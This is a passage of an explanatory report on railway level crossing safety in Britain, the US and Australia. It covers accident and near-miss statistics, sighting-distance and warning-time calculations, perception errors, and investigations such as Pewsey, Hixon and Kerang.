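Accident figures are even weaker evidence of safety at a single crossing. At 1.9 deaths per 1,000 crossings per year, an average footpath crossing would have one death in about 530 years, so the absence of deaths at a crossing in living memory is almost no evidence that it is safe. Andrew Hall, RAIB's chief inspector, wrote in the branch's annual report that fatal accidents can look random where they are rare and near misses are common, and that an absence of serious accidents does not necessarily mean safety.

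Hughes encountered this difficulty when he tested the tools that railways use to predict risk. All of them start from the amount of traffic, usually the number of road users per day multiplied by the number of trains. He found no published evidence that any of the tools predicted accurately, and none of the traffic models he could test matched British collisions well. A model based on American collisions from the 1930s did better than one devised in the 1980s specifically for British crossings. Hughes then used machine learning to look for links between collisions and the features of each crossing, but found only a weak link with traffic. The layout of a crossing may well matter, but there were 67 vehicle collisions in ten years and almost 99% of British crossings had none, so the software had very little to learn from.

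### Near misses

Near misses, in which a train almost hits somebody, are far more common than deaths. British railways recorded 342 near misses with pedestrians at crossings in 2020/21, then the most since records began in 2002/03, and 426 in 2023/24. Chance typically changes a count of around 400 by only about 20 a year, so it probably does not explain the whole increase. But deaths fell from five to one between those years, so the number of near misses does not reliably predict the number of deaths.

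Published figures for 2024/25 disagree on whether pedestrian near misses rose or fell. RSSB reported a 14% fall, which would make about 366. Network Rail's *Railway safety campaign launches as accidental deaths hit five-year high* (2025) put the number at 457 out of 467 near misses in total, which would be a 7% rise. RSSB published new guidance on reporting near misses during that year, and the two organisations may also have counted different events, but neither organisation explains the difference. RSSB also reported about 13% more near misses with vehicles. If Network Rail's figures are right, only ten near misses involved anyone other than a pedestrian, so a 13% rise would be roughly one extra event.

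A near miss enters the figures only if somebody, usually the train driver, notices and reports it. A driver may not see a walker who steps clear in the dark, and drivers may differ on which incidents are close enough to report. Hall thought near misses were probably under-reported. The count rises when a railway encourages its drivers to report more, even if nobody takes greater risks, and falls when drivers tire of the paperwork.

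The near-miss count also does not account for how often people used the crossings. Near misses increased in 2020/21, the first year of the pandemic, when many people took up walking near home. More walkers would produce more near misses even if each was as careful as before. ORR attributed much of the increase to changes in behaviour, including people ignoring barriers, getting distracted by companions or phones, or stopping to photograph the railway. Without usage figures for that year, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributed. RSSB was more cautious about later trends and said that causes were difficult to identify.

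Near-miss reports are more useful for identifying crossings to inspect than for measuring trends. Five reports from one footpath crossing in a month give the railway a reason to check the view from the decision point, regardless of the national total. RSSB recommends using such reports to prompt a risk assessment of the crossing concerned.

### Causes on the form

National figures depend on how each death is classified. ORR defines a trespasser as a person who enters a prohibited area through deliberate or risk-taking behaviour, so someone who leaves the boards of a footpath crossing to take a short cut along the track may count as a trespasser instead of a crossing user. The main line had 17 trespass deaths and 293 suicides or suspected suicides in 2024/25. If investigators had wrongly classed five accidental crossing deaths as suicides, the true number would have been twice the official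 one.

ORR's ten-year table excludes suicides because they are not accidents, but the distinction matters less to the people on the train. In 2004, at Ufton Nervet in Berkshire, a driver who intended suicide parked a car on the crossing. A passenger train hit it and derailed, killing the car driver, the train driver and five passengers. No one on a train in Britain has been killed in a crossing accident since. A car that had stalled in the same spot could have derailed the train in the same way.

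"Human error" is a less consistent label, because it depends on how far the person filling in the form looks for causes. The American figure of 94% comes from railroads' own reports. Britain's RAIB can investigate causes much more thoroughly, but it examines few crossing accidents. Between 2021 and 2025, it carried out ten full investigations or shorter safety digests on crossing accidents and near misses. In the three years to March 2025 alone, there were 11 deaths at crossings and 18 collisions with vehicles. Most crossing accidents therefore get no independent RAIB investigation, and their recorded causes come from less thorough inquiries.

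Those investigations often reveal more than the immediate error. At Pewsey, a pedestrian walked in front of a train travelling at about 93 mph, which a brief report could record as pedestrian error. RAIB's *Pedestrian struck by a train at Pewsey footpath crossing* (2026) also covers a closed alternative route and weaknesses in how the railway controlled the risk. In three other cases, at Redcar, Nordan Farm and Helpston, the signaller's actions created the danger. "Signaller error" would be an accurate entry for all three, but RAIB also questioned the signallers' training, competence and supervision.

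### How far the risk has fallen

Britain has the best documented long-run decline, but it varied by type of crossing. An earlier paper by Evans, *Fatal accidents at railway level crossings in Great Britain 1946–2009*, divided crossings into railway-controlled, automatic and passive. The rate of fatal accidents fell at railway-controlled crossings but not at automatic ones, which had the highest rate per crossing. At passive crossings it remained almost constant for more than sixty years. In that period railways trained their signallers and improved their equipment, but a walker at a stile still had to look and listen. This suggests that progress came mainly where the railway had control, though changes in traffic may have contributed.

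Deaths also appear to have fallen in more recent years. Hughes counted 86 deaths in collisions at British crossings between 2006 and 2016, and ORR counted 61 between 2013 and 2023. If both used the same definition, the annual average fell from 8.6 to 6.1, a drop probably too large to be due to chance.

Network Rail measures its progress with the All Level Crossing Risk Model, a computer model that estimates the harm to expect at each crossing in a year. Its unit is "fatalities and weighted injuries", in which ten major injuries or 200 of the more serious minor ones equal one death. The estimated total fell from about 18.3 in 2009/10 to 12.8 in 2014/15, a drop of 30%. ORR credits the drop to dedicated funds for crossings, which Network Rail's head office managed closely. Progress then slowed. From 2019 the company had no separate fund for crossings, and its regional managers made the decisions.

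The total for 2024/25 was 8.4, less than half the figure fifteen years earlier. But when Network Rail switched to a new version of the model around 2021, the estimate fell from between 11.3 and 11.8 to about 8.7. That drop makes up between a quarter and a third of the whole decline, and may not reflect any change at the crossings.

By February 2026, Network Rail estimated that its improvements since April 2024 were preventing 0.541 fatalities and weighted injuries a year, already more than its five-year target of 0.471. In the same year, Hines reported that crossing risk and deaths were rising. Risk and deaths can rise even when the target is met, because the target covers only the harm that Network Rail expects its improvements to prevent. More walkers, more trains or less careful users elsewhere could offset that reduction.

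## Crossings where the user is the only protection

A person walking up to a passive crossing has to notice the railway, look both ways, detect any train, judge when it will arrive, decide whether there is time and then get across. Failing at any step can be fatal, because no equipment at the crossing will stop the walker or the train. The railway has little influence over most of these steps, but it has some control over how far along the track a walker can see, and a short calculation gives the distance needed.

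### How far away the train must be visible

Suppose a walker has to cover 9 metres from the decision point on one side to safety on the other, at 1.2 metres per second. Crossing takes 9 ÷ 1.2 = 7.5 seconds. A train at 93 mph travels 41.6 metres per second, so it covers about 310 metres in that time. The walker must be able to see or hear the train from at least that far away, or it could arrive before they are clear. In general, this minimum sighting distance is the train's speed multiplied by the time the walker needs. The table gives it in metres for three walking speeds and four train speeds.

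| Walking speed | Time to cross 9 m | 40 mph | 60 mph | 93 mph | 100 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 7.5 s | 134 | 201 | 312 | 335 |
| 1.0 m/s | 9.0 s | 161 | 241 | 374 | 402 |
| 0.8 m/s | 11.3 s | 201 | 302 | 468 | 503 |

Someone walking with a stick at 0.8 metres per second needs to see a 93 mph train from nearly 470 metres away, one and a half times the distance needed at 1.2 metres per second. A crossing with just enough visibility for the faster walker is therefore unsafe for the slower one, who has no way of knowing it. The figures also allow no time between looking and stepping off, but in practice people look one way, then the other, and perhaps shorten the dog's lead. Each second of delay adds 42 metres to the distance needed for a 93 mph train.

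Weather can quickly shorten a user's view of the track. Modern Railways' *Fog around crossings* describes a death in February 2019 at Tibberton No 8, a footpath crossing in Worcestershire, where a train travelling at 100 mph hit a pedestrian in fog. RAIB concluded that the fog had made the crossing unsafe. By the calculation above, a walker there would have needed to see at least 335 metres along the track, but people in fog cannot tell how much of it is hidden.

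### Why careful people get it wrong

Some people do not look for trains before they start to cross. In January 2025 a train travelling at about 50 mph killed an 11-year-old who was walking to school over Bourneview crossing in south London. According to RAIB's *Report 08/2025* (2025), the child was probably distracted by a phone and did not perceive the risk. The child looked up when the driver sounded the horn, but was already starting to cross.

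Adults who know a crossing well can stop checking for trains because not checking almost always turns out fine. On a line with 20 trains a day, spread evenly, someone who took 7.5 seconds to cross and never looked would be on the crossing as a train arrived about once in 580 trips (20 × 7.5 ÷ 86,400 = 0.0017). At two trips a day, that is more than nine months of uneventful trips on average. Each uneventful trip strengthens the expectation that no train is coming, and a person who expects no train is more likely to miss one.

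Users who look before crossing can still be hit by a train. In April 2022 a woman with a dog and a wheeled trolley bag began to cross at Lady Howard crossing in Surrey shortly after a train had passed, and a second train coming the other way killed her. According to RailUK's *RAIB Report*, she had looked twice but was apparently unaware of the second train. She may well have believed that the danger had passed with the first train.

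A walker who does see the train still has to judge how soon it will arrive. From beside the track, the train is almost head-on, so it hardly moves sideways and the main sign of its approach is that it looks bigger. At 310 metres, a train 2.75 metres wide looks about as wide as the full moon. At 93 mph, it takes 3.7 seconds to halve that distance and look twice as wide. The train is then only 3.7 seconds away, and a walker who waited for the growth to become obvious has lost half the time needed to cross.

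People also misjudge speed because a large object appears to move more slowly than a small one travelling equally fast. A landing airliner, for example, seems slower than a small jet at the same speed. RAIB's report on the death at Pewsey cites the psychologist Herschel Leibowitz, who described this bias for trains in 1985. Clark, Perrone and Isler found in 2013 that people watching simulated trains and cars approach underestimated the train's speed relative to the car's. The simulation shows the direction of the error but not how many collisions it causes, because a real walker can also hear the train and can choose to wait for any train in sight. The bias matters most to people willing to cross in front of a train they have seen, and motorists used to judging gaps between cars are probably the most at risk.

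It is often impossible to tell afterwards which step failed. In January 2026 a car on an unsealed road near Cressy, in the Australian state of Victoria, slowed and paused a short distance from the track, then drove in front of a freight train. Both people in the car died. ATSB's *Collision between a road vehicle and train 6PM9, Reddies Road level crossing* (2026) bases this sequence on witness accounts. The pause suggests that the driver knew the crossing was there. We can only guess whether the driver failed to see the train or saw it and misjudged it, and the two errors need different remedies. According to ATSB's *Cressy level crossing collision investigation* (2026), the response has been to clear vegetation and plan a stop sign. Clearing the vegetation helps only a driver who had not seen the train. The stop sign would require drivers to do roughly what this one did, though it could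 make them stop where the view is better.

### What drivers did with a better view

Clearing bushes is one of the cheapest improvements at a passive crossing, which has no lights or barriers, but people may respond to a better view by taking less care, an effect psychologists call risk compensation. In 1996, Nicholas Ward and Gerald Wilde looked for this effect by comparing how drivers approached one such crossing before and after work to open up the view to each side. Drivers approached faster once they could see further along the track.

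Wilde had already proposed a strong theory about such behaviour. He held that people accept a certain level of risk, and that when a road becomes safer they change how they drive until the risk returns to that level. If he was right, clearing sight lines would save drivers time but would not reduce deaths. A weaker claim, that drivers offset some of the safety benefit, is much easier to defend.

Drivers who speed up because they can see further may lose some or all of the safety benefit, depending on how much faster they go. Suppose that clearing a corner lets drivers see along the track from 50 metres before the rails, and that they take 2 seconds to react and then brake at 4 m/s². At 40 km/h a car needs 38 metres to stop, so a driver who sees a train from that point can stop in time. At 60 km/h it needs 68 metres, so a driver who sped up from 40 to 60 because of the better view would run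 onto the crossing.

Drivers who approach faster are not necessarily in more danger, though. A driver who can see half a kilometre of empty track has less reason to slow down than one who can see 50 metres, so going faster may be sensible. The danger depends on the margin left when a train is coming, which cannot be worked out from approach speeds alone. Collisions at any single crossing are also too rare to show whether faster approaches are more dangerous.

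A study of one crossing can show that drivers adapt to a change there, so a railway should not assume they will behave as before. It is weak evidence that adaptation cancels the benefit of the change. Road surfaces and trains differ at other crossings, and even at the same crossing the season or the mix of drivers may change between the two sets of observations.

Pedestrians also have less scope to compensate than motorists. A walker can hardly double their pace, although they can look once instead of twice. People can only compensate for changes they notice. If the railway slows its trains, walkers gain seconds to cross but the crossing looks the same, so they cannot compensate until they learn that the trains are slow.

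### The death at Pewsey

At Pewsey, in Wiltshire, clearing vegetation would not have given pedestrians enough warning, because the track curves and a bridge parapet hides approaching trains. RAIB's *Pedestrian struck by a train at Pewsey footpath crossing, Pewsey, Wiltshire* (2026) reports that Network Rail allowed 7.8 seconds for a pedestrian to cross. A train at the 100 mph speed limit covers about 350 metres in that time, but pedestrians on the north side could see trains clearly only from about 170 metres, or 3.8 seconds, away. They therefore could not rely on sight alone to cross safely at normal walking pace.

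Network Rail relied on the train's horn to make up the difference. A whistle board, a trackside sign instructing train drivers to sound the horn, stood about 580 metres from the crossing.

Shirley Pope, who was 82, had been using the crossing four or five times a week since September 2024. Witnesses regarded her as independent and capable, with no difficulty in walking or thinking. She had moderate hearing loss and hearing aids for both ears. On the afternoon of 26 February 2025 she was walking her dog from north to south, in a woollen hat that probably covered both ears. She was wearing only her right hearing aid, and the train came from her left.

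About 14.5 seconds before the collision, with the train at 97 mph, the driver sounded the horn for 0.9 seconds, as the rules required. Pope was probably still near the gate. The horn would have stopped before she reached the decision point, where the sign tells people to stop, look and listen. The train was then out of sight round the curve, so she could have looked carefully and seen an empty line.

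The driver first saw her when the train was about 205 metres away and she was already walking across the nearer track. The driver sounded the horn repeatedly, then braked, but the train slowed by only about 4 mph. About two seconds before impact, she was level with the last rail of the nearer track and sped up towards the far side. She was almost clear when the train hit her.

RAIB could not establish why she went on. She had between two and four seconds to realise a train was coming and choose whether to stop, go back or hurry forward. RAIB cited research suggesting that people already moving towards a place of safety they can see find it easier to continue than to stop or step backwards. If she had stopped instead of speeding up, the train would probably have passed in front of her. The blasts that alerted her may therefore have come at the worst time, when she was committed to crossing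 but not yet in the train's path.

Paying closer attention would probably not have saved her. RAIB brought the same train back to Pewsey in August 2025 and measured how much of the horn's sound reached the crossing. It counted a blast as clearly audible if the sound exceeded the background noise by at least 13 decibels, as the international standard for danger signals requires.

| Listener on the north side | Blasts not clearly audible at the gate | Blasts not clearly audible at the decision point |
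|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing or mild hearing loss | 67% | 33% |
| Pope, with one hearing aid | 83% | 70% |
| Pope, with no hearing aids | 100% | 100% |

Two people standing beside the line that afternoon, 125 metres from the crossing on the side the train came from, also missed the horn at the whistle board, though they heard the later blasts. Pope's hearing made matters worse, but the horn was already an unreliable warning for everybody at this crossing. In Kletz's terms this was a mismatch between the task and the person's ability, which greater care could not have overcome.

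Until September 2024, Pope normally took another route. A small footbridge beside the railway led to Hollybush Lane, which passes under the tracks about 170 metres from the crossing. Network Rail closed the footbridge that month because its timber had decayed. It had planned to replace the bridge in 2023 or 2024, but money was short, and it later postponed the repair until after 2028. Its bridge staff were not required to consider where walkers would go instead. Many walkers used the crossing, where a count just after the accident found an average of 71 users a day, compared with 35 before the closure.

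### How a faint horn passed every check

Whistle boards date from a time when train horns were louder. British Rail's listening trials in the late 1960s led to horns of 120 to 125 decibels, measured 5 metres in front of the train, so that people could hear them clearly at about 400 metres. People living near the line complained about the horns on newer trains, and research for the industry in 2006 concluded that the horns did more harm to neighbours' health than good to crossing users. Changes to the standards cut the required level for new trains travelling at 50 to 100 mph by about 20 decibels, a hundredfold reduction in sound power. Drivers now sound only the low tone at whistle boards, and do not sound the horn there at all between 23:59 and 06:00. The train at Pewsey was travelling at 97 mph and sounded its horn at the quieter setting, because it switched to the louder one only above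 100 mph.

Network Rail's own guidance should have raised doubts about the crossing at Pewsey. It recommended whistle boards only where trains were slow and infrequent, the boards were no more than 400 metres from the crossing, and the warning was equal in both directions. Pewsey had a 100 mph limit, 153 trains a day and a board at 580 metres, and its warnings were unequal because some trains stopped at the nearby station. The local managers had never formally checked the crossing against the guidance. Network Rail's specialists told RAIB that staff should treat such guidance as mandatory, but the company classed it as a type of document for which nobody monitors compliance.

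The managers did check whether they could hear the horn. In October 2021 the crossing manager stood at the decision point, listened to ten trains and heard every one. A trainee inspector from ORR visited in March 2024 and also judged the warnings audible. Both were standing still and waiting for a horn, and people can pick out a sound barely above the background when they expect it. A walker chatting to a friend on the way to the gate does not have that advantage. The procedure required background noise to be measured only if the listener missed some of the trains, so nobody measured it.

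Moving the board closer would have made the horn louder at the crossing, but at 100 mph it would also have shortened the warning. From 580 metres, the train takes 13 seconds to arrive and the sound takes 1.7 seconds to reach the walker, which leaves a warning of about 11.3 seconds, close to Network Rail's figure of 11.2. From the recommended 400 metres, the warning would have been 7.8 seconds, exactly the time Network Rail allowed for crossing, so a walker would have had no margin. The condition about low speeds was therefore as important as the one about distance. At 100 mph, no position for the board would have given a warning both loud enough and long enough for a slower walker.

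Staff considered hearing loss in the assessment only if they knew that someone with hearing loss used the crossing. They looked for vulnerable users on camera footage, which can show a white stick but not deafness. In Pewsey, 28.5% of residents were 65 or over, compared with 18.6% nationally, so managers could have expected some walkers to be hard of hearing without identifying any of them.

The 2024 risk assessment contained errors as well. It put the view along the track at 265 metres instead of 170, and the average number of users at 24 a day when the survey data gave 35. When Network Rail corrected the inputs at RAIB's request, the estimated risk was about four times higher. This may have strengthened the case for miniature stop lights. Network Rail had valued their safety benefit at a tenth of their cost, or a quarter after a weighting in favour of safety. If the benefit rises in line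 with the risk, the weighted benefit would roughly equal the cost.

Despite the poor ratio, the company had decided to install lights by March 2024, but the local team dropped the scheme for lack of resources and the target moved to April 2029. Money was only part of the reason for the delay. Pewsey also needed a version that measures the speed of trains calling at the station, which Network Rail still had not approved for general use in May 2026. Another device, which imitates a train horn at the crossing, won approval in 2015, but the company stopped new installations in 2016 in favour of a cheaper design that it later abandoned.

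According to Network Rail, 753 footpath crossings have whistle boards. At 376 of them the view is too short on at least one approach, and about 70% of these have a speed limit above 60 mph. RAIB has asked Network Rail to reconsider whether whistle boards are adequate at such crossings, and to use slower trains or better warnings while it works on permanent solutions. The line at Pewsey where Pope died now has a 40 mph limit, which Network Rail imposed after another incident in May 2025, when it found that somebody else with hearing loss was using the crossing. At 40 mph the 170-metre view gives walkers 9.5 seconds, and they need 7.8 to cross, so they can again rely on looking.

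### Chestnut Grove and Bax

At Pewsey, Network Rail shut the safer route and left the crossing open. At Chestnut Grove, a footpath crossing in Burton Joyce, near Nottingham, it had originally requested a temporary closure of the path, according to Nottinghamshire County Council's *Statement*. But its meetings with the county and parish councils led to recommendations to keep the crossing open. A train killed a young person there just after 7 pm on 26 November 2025. Two days later, Network Rail announced in *Closure of Nottinghamshire footpath crossing* (2025) that the council had granted an emergency closure.

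The train was travelling at about 60 mph, according to RAIB's *Fatal accident at Chestnut Grove footpath crossing*, so a walker crossing at 1.2 metres per second would have needed to see about 200 metres along the track, much less than at Pewsey. But it was dark, and at night a walker sees a train's headlights long before its outline. A point of light gives little idea of the train's size, distance or speed.

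Bax, a user-worked crossing in Kent, had the miniature stop lights that Pewsey was waiting for. On 13 July 2025 a passenger train hit a delivery van on the crossing and killed its driver. RAIB found that a green light had almost certainly led him to believe it was safe to proceed (International Business Times UK, *UK Investigators Link Driver's Fatal Level Crossing Crash to Misleading Green Light*, 2026). Unclear instructions, inadequate training and limits on further safety upgrades also contributed. The lights removed the need to judge a train's speed, but they also gave the driver a signal he could wrongly trust.

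That trust is more dangerous at crossings with hand-worked gates than on a footpath. A lone driver has to open the near gate, walk across to open the far one, walk back, drive over, walk back to close the near gate and return to the vehicle, crossing the line five times for one delivery. A green light may turn red before the driver is back behind the wheel, so the driver has to check it before each crossing. A driver who doesn't know the crossing will do so only if the instructions make this clear.

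Delivery drivers are often unfamiliar with the crossings they use. In October 2017 a train at 89 mph hit a parcel van at Frognal Farm, a user-worked crossing near Teynham, a few miles from Bax. RAIB's *Report 12/2018 Frognal Farm* (2018) says the landowner or other authorised user was responsible for briefing visitors, and a green button opened the gates. Drivers are used to green meaning go, but this button only worked the gates and did not show whether it was safe to cross.

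## Lights and half-barriers: warnings that can be missed or ignored

At an automatic half-barrier crossing, road users no longer have to find the train and judge its speed, only notice a red light and stop. Some drivers miss the light, and others see it but don't stop. Nobody checks that the crossing is empty, so the railway has no second safeguard against either error.

### From the first light to the train

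The Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) sets out the warning sequence that British engineers had settled on by the 1960s and their reasons for each step. An approaching train starts the sequence by pressing a treadle at the track. In case the treadle fails, the train also completes an electric circuit through the rails. Engineers placed the treadle where the fastest permitted train would be 24 seconds from the crossing. At Hixon in Staffordshire, where the limit was 85 mph, that was 1,000 yards away.

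| Seconds after the fastest train reaches the treadle | What happens at the crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | Red lights flash and bells ring |
| 8 | Barriers start to fall |
| 16 | Barriers are fully down |
| 24 | Train arrives |
| As soon as the train has passed | Lights go out and barriers rise |

The first 8 seconds are for drivers who are already close. For a car at 60 mph, the Ministry allowed 60 feet for the driver to react and 360 feet to brake, twice the braking distance in the Highway Code. A car covers those 420 feet in about 5 seconds, so a driver who is nearer than that when the lights start can carry on and cross before the barriers move. The next 8 seconds depend mostly on the machinery, although the Ministry wanted the barriers to fall quickly enough that nobody would try to dodge under them.

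The last 8 seconds let a vehicle already on the crossing get clear. The Ministry thought this adequate for the 95% of traffic that moved at more than 20 mph. It kept the interval short to reduce delays and to leave impatient drivers no time to go round the barrier. By 2011 the British sequence began with an amber light, and the minimum had risen from 24 seconds to 27.

The equipment is designed to fail safe, meaning that a fault should produce a warning. If the power goes off, the barriers come down and batteries keep the lights and bells working for twelve hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes the same principle for American crossings. But between 1964 and 1967, when the number of automatic crossings in Britain grew from 15 to 205, the railway recorded 19 failures in which the equipment gave no warning, seven of them caused by rusty rails.

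Failing safe can also cause false alarms. A driver who waits at a lowered barrier for a train that never comes learns that the warning can be wrong, and may trust it less next time. Before the fatal collision at Henrietta, New York, in 2004, railroad employees had switched off the crossing signals because of false alarms.

### How long a warning should last

British engineers thought a long warning would be more dangerous than one of 24 seconds, although it would help anyone slow to get off the rails. J. H. Fraser, chief signal engineer of the British Transport Commission, which ran the railways, told a parliamentary committee in 1957 that a short interval teaches the public "there is no chance of beating the thing". If a train always follows within seconds of the barrier coming down, people are less tempted to go round it.

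The treadle is fixed in place, so slower trains cause longer waits at the crossing. A train at 85 mph covers Hixon's 1,000 yards in 24 seconds, but one at 40 mph takes 51 seconds and one at 30 mph takes 68. The British rules of the 1960s let the slowest train take up to 40 seconds longer than the fastest, so a driver could wait anywhere from 24 to 64 seconds. If the difference would have been greater, the railway had to add equipment that measured the train's speed. The American equivalent, the constant warning time system, uses a train's speed and distance to estimate its arrival time and starts the warning accordingly. The Federal Highway Administration studied this system in the mid-1980s.

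In *Assessment of Warning Time Needs at Railroad-Highway Grade Crossings*, Stephen Richards and K. W. Heathington (1990) analysed the actions of more than 3,500 motorists during 445 train arrivals at three crossings near Knoxville, Tennessee. Many more drivers took risks when the warning lasted longer than 30 to 40 seconds. In a separate laboratory study, most drivers expected a train within 20 seconds of the lights coming on. They began to lose confidence in the warning after about 40 seconds at crossings with lights alone and about 60 seconds at crossings with gates.

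Most of the drivers who crossed during the warning did so within 5 seconds of arriving, which complicates the idea that long waits wear down people's patience. A longer warning would produce more violations even if nobody became impatient. If one in ten drivers crosses on arrival, and drivers arrive at a steady rate, twice as many will cross during a 60-second warning as during a 30-second one.

Many of these extra violations are harmless at the time, because a driver who crosses 50 seconds before the train has plenty of time. But the lights look the same whether the train is 50 seconds away or 15, so a driver who has crossed safely in front of slow trains may try it in front of a fast one.

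The exact threshold is uncertain because the evidence comes from three crossings around one American city and from a laboratory, where people may tolerate different waits than they do on the road. There is less doubt that compliance falls when the wait is too long, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic gates*, part of its toolkit for crossing designers, gives the same warning. At a British half-barrier crossing of the 1960s, the slowest trains would have kept drivers waiting about as long as the Tennessee drivers were willing to trust a gate.

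### The transporter at Hixon

On 6 January 1968 a road transporter was taking a 120-ton transformer from a factory in Stafford to a depot just beyond the Hixon crossing. The transporter was 148 feet long, with a tractor at each end. The barriers were up and the lights were off when it arrived, so its leading driver, B. H. Groves, drove onto the crossing at about 2 mph.

A vehicle is safe only when its tail has passed the far rail. At Hixon the far rail was 30 feet past the nearer barrier, so the 148-foot transporter had to travel 178 feet. At 2 mph (2.93 feet per second), this takes 61 seconds. A driver who starts to cross while the lights are off can count on only 24 seconds before a train arrives.

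| Vehicle | Length (feet) | Speed (mph) | Time to clear a 30-foot crossing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Articulated lorry | 42 | 5 | 10 |
| Longest load allowed without a special permit | 90 | 3 | 27 |
| Hixon transporter at its speed before the crossing | 148 | 4 | 30 |
| Hixon transporter as driven | 148 | 2 | 61 |

The third row uses the speed at which hauliers customarily took exceptional loads over level crossings. Such a load needed no special permit from the Ministry, but it also could not reliably get across. The inquiry calculated that the transporter would have had to exceed 6 mph to get across. The minimum speed calculated from the distances is a little over 5 mph, so the inquiry presumably allowed a margin.

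The transporter was across both tracks when an express from Manchester, running at about 75 mph, reached the treadles. One of the barriers came down on the transformer. Groves saw the train and accelerated, as did A. L. Illsley in the rear tractor, although this took him into the train's path. The express hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer. Three railwaymen in the locomotive and eight passengers died. The inquiry thought that a hit nearer the centre could have caused many more casualties, so the two drivers probably saved lives by reacting quickly when the crossing equipment could no longer prevent a collision.

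The railway had foreseen slow vehicles and put up a notice at the crossing telling drivers of exceptional or heavy loads to telephone the signaller first. The notice measured only about 14 inches by 30 and stood behind a fence on railway land, and none of the crew noticed it. Groves had recognised the crossing as an automatic one but had never used one. He told the inquiry he had thought "there must be something in the mechanism to put the signal at stop". His assumption was a mistake in HSE's sense. At many of the older gated crossings he would have been right, because interlocking held the trains back.

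Groves was also being careful of the overhead electric wires. His load was 3 inches taller than the height on the warning sign, so he halved his speed to let the crew watch the gap between the load and the wires. That doubled his time on the rails.

Other people could have told him. The Ministry department that prescribed the transporter's route dealt with bridges, and the Ministry's own Railway Inspectorate never told it where the automatic crossings were. British Railways had known about the hazard since an incident with a large vehicle at Leominster more than a year earlier, but according to Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* (1968), it failed to warn the haulier how important the telephone call was.

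Lengthening the warning would have been a poor remedy. To give the transporter time to clear the crossing, it would have had to last more than a minute for the fastest trains and up to 40 seconds longer for the slowest. About 870 vehicles a day used the crossing, and nearly all needed only a few seconds to cross. Their drivers would have faced long waits for the sake of a very rare load and, judging by the Tennessee evidence, many would have stopped trusting the lights.

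The inquiry's critics wanted the train driver to be warned too. Palmer and Stuart (1968), in *Safety last*, argued that the express needed about a mile to stop, but its driver had no warning until the last bend, 300 yards from the crossing. Stuart was an express driver. Brian Gibbens, the barrister who led the inquiry, admitted that he had started with the same objection.

Gibbens changed his mind because signals would lengthen the wait at the crossing. At 85 mph a train driver needs to see the first, cautionary signal for about 15 seconds before reaching it, and then needs another 36 seconds to stop at the red one. That makes 51 seconds, before adding the time to close the barriers and to travel from the red signal to the crossing. Signals would therefore remove most of the saving in delay. The Ministry had calculated that half-barriers at a crossing at Hensall in Yorkshire would cut the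 time road users lost from 78 vehicle-hours a day to about 3½. The longer wait would also tempt more motorists to go round the barriers, so half-barriers work only with a warning too short for the train to stop.

Hansard (1968) records that the Minister of Transport, Richard Marsh, accepted that the Ministry shared the blame and agreed with Gibbens that half-barriers were reasonably safe. An MP objected that the public wanted them to be very safe. Marsh promised to treat as urgent a change to the timing when a second train follows the first.

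If a second train reached the treadle just as the barriers were starting to rise, the lights went out, the barriers rose fully and the sequence began again, leaving as little as 18 seconds before the train arrived. At Trent Road in Beckingham, in April 1968, a car had just started across when the lights came on again. Its engine stalled and would not restart. The express killed the passengers and the driver, who was trying to push the car clear. The driver had obeyed every signal, so neither a fine nor road safety education would have helped.

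### The lorry at Kerang

Drivers can also miss a warning that is long enough. On 5 June 2007 an articulated lorry drove into the side of a passenger train at a crossing near Kerang in Victoria, Australia. The collision tore open two carriages and killed 11 passengers. The crossing had no barriers, but its flashing lights and bells were working.

According to the Chief Investigator's *Level Crossing Collision V/Line Passenger Train 8042 and a Truck Near Kerang* (2007), the official Victorian inquiry, the lights started about 25 seconds before the train reached the crossing. The lorry, travelling at about 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), was then roughly 700 metres away. A driver could count on seeing the lights from 305 metres, or 11 seconds, away. A lorry at that speed stops in about 170 metres, assuming the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for reacting and braking at 4 m/s². The driver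 therefore had about 5 seconds to notice the lights and still stop, but he began to brake only about 50 metres from the crossing.

The lorry driver declined to be interviewed, and the Chief Investigator could not determine why he missed the warning. Several conditions could have contributed. The sun was almost straight ahead, and investigators who drove the same approach nine days later found strong glare from the road. The road curved until 106 metres from the crossing, so the lights may not have stayed in the lorry driver's direct line of sight. Trees hid most of the train. The train driver sounded the horn near the whistle board, about 450 metres away, for only a third of a second, and few people would hear that inside a lorry's cab.

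Expectation may have mattered as much as visibility. The lorry was on a regular weekly run. If six trains a day use a crossing and each keeps the lights flashing for 40 seconds, the lights are on for 240 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or one second in 360. Someone who crosses twice a week would find them flashing about once every three and a half years. The Chief Investigator cites an NTSB study in which drivers who had been in collisions at passive crossings thought there were only a half or a third as many trains as there really were. Drivers who don't expect a train may not expect flashing lights either.

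In *The crash at Kerang*, Salmon, Read and colleagues (2013) developed this into a psychological explanation. People deal with familiar situations using schemas, stored patterns of what usually happens and what to do. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the driver probably looked towards the crossing but applied the schema for one with no train coming, and so didn't notice that the lights were flashing. Researchers call this a looked-but-failed-to-see error. It is unintentional, so the threat of a penalty would not have prevented it.

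The explanation fits the driver's late braking and the official finding that he noticed the vehicles waiting on the other side before he noticed the lights. But almost any failure to see a signal in a familiar place would fit it, so one accident does little to confirm it. Glare alone might have kept him from noticing the lights sooner.

Salmon and colleagues also traced the accident to factors elsewhere in the system, in keeping with Reason's approach. In a later talk, *Behaviour by design*, Read, Liddell and colleagues (2022) argued more generally that human error is a consequence and not a cause.

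Events before the accident give this some support. Between December 2005 and July 2006, people reported six near misses at the crossing. The train operator, V/Line, wrote to the authorities about the behaviour of motorists. The police then published an article in the local newspaper and spoke on the radio, while the infrastructure manager checked the lights and found that they worked. But if drivers were failing to see the lights, an article about obeying them was the wrong remedy. Six near misses at one crossing in eight months suggest that the layout deserved at least as much attention as the motorists.

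Three days after the collision, Safety Solutions' *Government inaction blamed for tragedy at Kerang* (2007) quoted Geoff Dell, president of the Safety Institute of Australia, as saying that even Australia's better crossings were not fail-safe. Dell meant that a crossing should prevent a collision even when the driver makes the error, which lights alone cannot do. Signal engineers would disagree with him, because their equipment does give a warning when it breaks. Collisions between trains and heavy road vehicles have remained a problem in Australia. ATSB's *Review of level crossing collisions involving trains and heavy road vehicles* counted 24 people killed or seriously injured in them between July 2014 and August 2022.

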